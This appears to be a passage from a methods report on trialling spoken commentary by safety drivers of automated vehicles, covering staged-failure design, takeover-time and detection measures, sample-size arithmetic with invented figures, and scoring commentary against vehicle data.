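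Six failures at irregular intervals over four hours would be a reasonable compromise, because more would yield more data but keep drivers on edge. One should come in the first half hour and one in the last, to show whether commentary helps more as the shift goes on. The shift should also include similar events that the vehicle handles correctly, because a driver who brakes for everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

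### What to record

The fleet should settle on two main outcomes before the trial starts. The first is detection, the share of failures the driver responded to while a crash was still avoidable. The second is takeover time, measured from when the failure first became visible to when the driver steered or braked. Wang and colleagues counted a takeover once the driver had turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake beyond 10% of its travel. A rule like this applies equally to silent and speaking drivers.

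Having drivers press a button each time they notice a hazard would make it possible to measure noticing separately from acting, but pressing the button might itself keep them alert and would compete with speaking.

Takeover time can mislead on its own, because a two-second reaction may be fast enough for a slow drift but much too late for a swerve. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, staged steering faults of different severity and found that people took longer to react to the milder ones. They preferred to measure how many seconds remained before the car would leave its lane. They also argue against relying on averages, since two conditions can have similar averages while one produces more very late responses. A fleet should therefore report the slowest responses, and count failures that got no response separately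 instead of assigning them an arbitrary long time.

Video can show which part of a driver's response was late or missing. Pipkorn and colleagues noted the first frame in which each driver looked surprised, touched the wheel or began to steer, and measured braking from the car's signals. A driver who looks surprised early but steers late has noticed the problem and waited, and needs different training from one who never noticed it.

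### Weighing fewer lapses against slower responses

Commentary may make drivers less likely to lose attention while making attentive drivers slower. Let p be the chance that a driver is inattentive when a hazard appears, and q the chance that an attentive driver responds too late. If inattentive drivers always fail, the chance of failure is:

p + (1 − p)q

The inputs below are invented:

| Condition | p | q | Chance of failure |
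|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.118 |
| Speaking | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 0.107 |

In this example, commentary halves the lapses and triples the late responses, and the overall result is slightly better than with silent driving. The advantage disappears once q for commentary exceeds about 0.072, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.072 is roughly 0.118, the figure for silent drivers.

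How much a delay raises q depends on how much time the failure leaves the driver to respond. At 45 miles per hour, a vehicle travels about 6 metres in 0.3 seconds, which matters only if the driver has little time to spare. If every staged failure left ten seconds to respond, commentary would appear harmless.

The formula also overstates failures among inattentive drivers, because some of them will look up in time. If half of them do, the chance of failure falls to 0.068 for silent drivers and 0.082 for speaking drivers, so silence is better with the same p and q. With these inputs, commentary loses its advantage once more than about 22% of inattentive drivers look up in time. Nobody has measured that share for safety drivers, so it is safer for a fleet to count failures directly than to calculate them from estimates of p and q.

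### How many hazards the trial needs

Suppose silent drivers detect 90% of staged failures, and the fleet wants an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if commentary raises this to 95%. The number of independent hazards needed in each condition is:

7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430

The 7.85 comes from the 80% chance (known as power) and the usual 5% risk of a false positive. With six failures per shift, the fleet would need 72 shifts in each condition, or 36 drivers doing four shifts each.

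The true number is higher because hazards within a shift are not independent. A driver who slept badly may miss three of the six. Testing the same drivers in both conditions removes the steady differences between people, but drivers will still have bad days, and commentary may suit some better than others.

A common correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of hazards in a group and r measures how similar their outcomes are. If r were 0.1 (another invented figure), six hazards per shift would raise the total by half, to about 650 per condition. That would require 54 drivers and more than 860 hours of supervision.

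Few fleets could spare that. Distinguishing 80% detection from 95% takes only about 73 hazards per condition before the correction. Takeover time gives more information per hazard than a hit or miss, so a small trial is more likely to measure the delay from speaking than the change in detection. Each further technique needs its own set of shifts, so it makes sense to test one at a time.

A fleet cannot realistically detect small differences. Distinguishing the 11.8% from the 10.7% in the invented example would take about 13,000 independent hazards per condition. With 48 participants, Wang and colleagues calculated that they had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the displays they were comparing. If a fleet tests 20 drivers and finds no significant difference, it has not shown that commentary is harmless.

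### How commentary goes wrong in daily use

Drivers who commentate well in a trial may do it badly six months later. A fleet operator can find most problems by comparing drivers' commentary with what was happening around the vehicle.

| What goes wrong | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Stock phrases | The same words recur in different traffic, or the driver says "crossing, clear" with a pedestrian waiting |
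| Naming only harmless objects | The driver mentions signs and parked cars but leaves out the cyclist the vehicle is about to pass |
| Speech that lags the scene | Remarks begin after the vehicle has already reacted, or after the hazard has gone by |
| Talk that continues through a takeover | The driver finishes the sentence while braking or steering |
| Performing for the camera | The driver talks more on shifts that they know someone will review, but responds no sooner to staged failures |

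Hazard call-outs are supposed to use fixed words, so stock phrases become a problem only when they no longer depend on what the driver sees. Continuing to talk during a takeover is more worrying because it suggests that the driver has not learned to put control of the vehicle first. A supervisor should raise it after a single clear case.

Performing for the camera is the hardest problem to spot because the recording may sound excellent. A fleet can discourage it by reviewing randomly chosen stretches of ordinary shifts. It should also avoid ranking drivers by how much they say, because they could then score well simply by naming every parked car.

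### Scoring speech against vehicle data

Researchers have already recorded commentary alongside vehicle data, but the speakers were not safety drivers. *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (2022) used a driving instructor's commentary, recorded around London in a car with microphones, cameras and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance). The researchers matched three hours of his remarks to events such as stops and lane changes, and labelled each action with its cause. *HazAPP*, a trial of how parents teach teenagers to anticipate hazards, has a scoring scheme that a fleet could adapt more directly. Coders note whether the parent talks about a hazard, whether they do so before or after it would become critical, and whether they only name it or also explain the danger.

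To score timeliness, a fleet needs speech and vehicle data on the same clock. Suppose a van is partly blocking the lane:

1. At 10:14:02 the van comes into view.
2. At 10:14:04 the driver says, "Van, right edge, move out."
3. At 10:14:06 the vehicle begins to move out.
4. At 10:14:08 it would have been too late for the driver to avoid the van.

The driver spoke two seconds before the vehicle reacted and four seconds before the last safe moment. If the driver had spoken at 10:14:07, the remark would still have come in time, but the driver might only have been describing a movement they had felt. This kind of analysis is impossible without a clock signal. *NARRATE* (2026), an Australian collection of drivers' spoken explanations, had to discard one session whose event times could not be recovered.

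*NARRATE* also labels what drivers say by level of awareness: perceiving something, understanding it or predicting what will happen next. "Van" is at the first level and "the car should move out" is at the third. A safety driver whose comments stay at the first level for a whole shift probably isn't checking what the vehicle will do about the objects they name.

Omissions are harder to score than late remarks. Software can check which of the detected pedestrians and cyclists the driver mentioned, but someone has to watch a sample of the video and add the hazards the sensors missed. If the driver mentions something that isn't in the vehicle's log, an engineer should look at it before anyone marks it as a mistake.

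Silence may also mean that the driver was busy. In the *NARRATE* drives, an engineer in the back seat flagged events that were unsafe or impractical to discuss while driving, so that the driver could talk about them later. A fleet could ask the driver about a silent stretch at the next stop before counting it as an omission.

Automatic transcription can handle most of the recordings, and *Think Aloud Protocol Applied in Naturalistic Driving for Driving Rules Generation* proposes searching the transcripts for keywords. People still have to judge whether a remark was relevant, and they will sometimes disagree. *HazAPP* plans to have two people code about a fifth of the transcripts and to require a kappa of at least 0.61 on yes-or-no items. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

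In *Driving behaviour in adults with attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, two observers agreed well (kappa 0.87) on how drivers responded to staged events, but so poorly on when drivers' eyes had settled on something that the researchers left those data out. The main observer did not know which group each driver belonged to. A fleet can't hide from a coder that a driver is talking, but it can have someone else score the takeovers with the sound off, or measure them from the brake and steering signals.

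Nobody appears to have tested whether a safety driver's commentary score predicts how well that driver catches failures. The trial would provide the data to test this, because it records commentary and staged failures in the same shifts. If drivers with high scores miss as many failures as the rest, the fleet should stop using the score to judge drivers.
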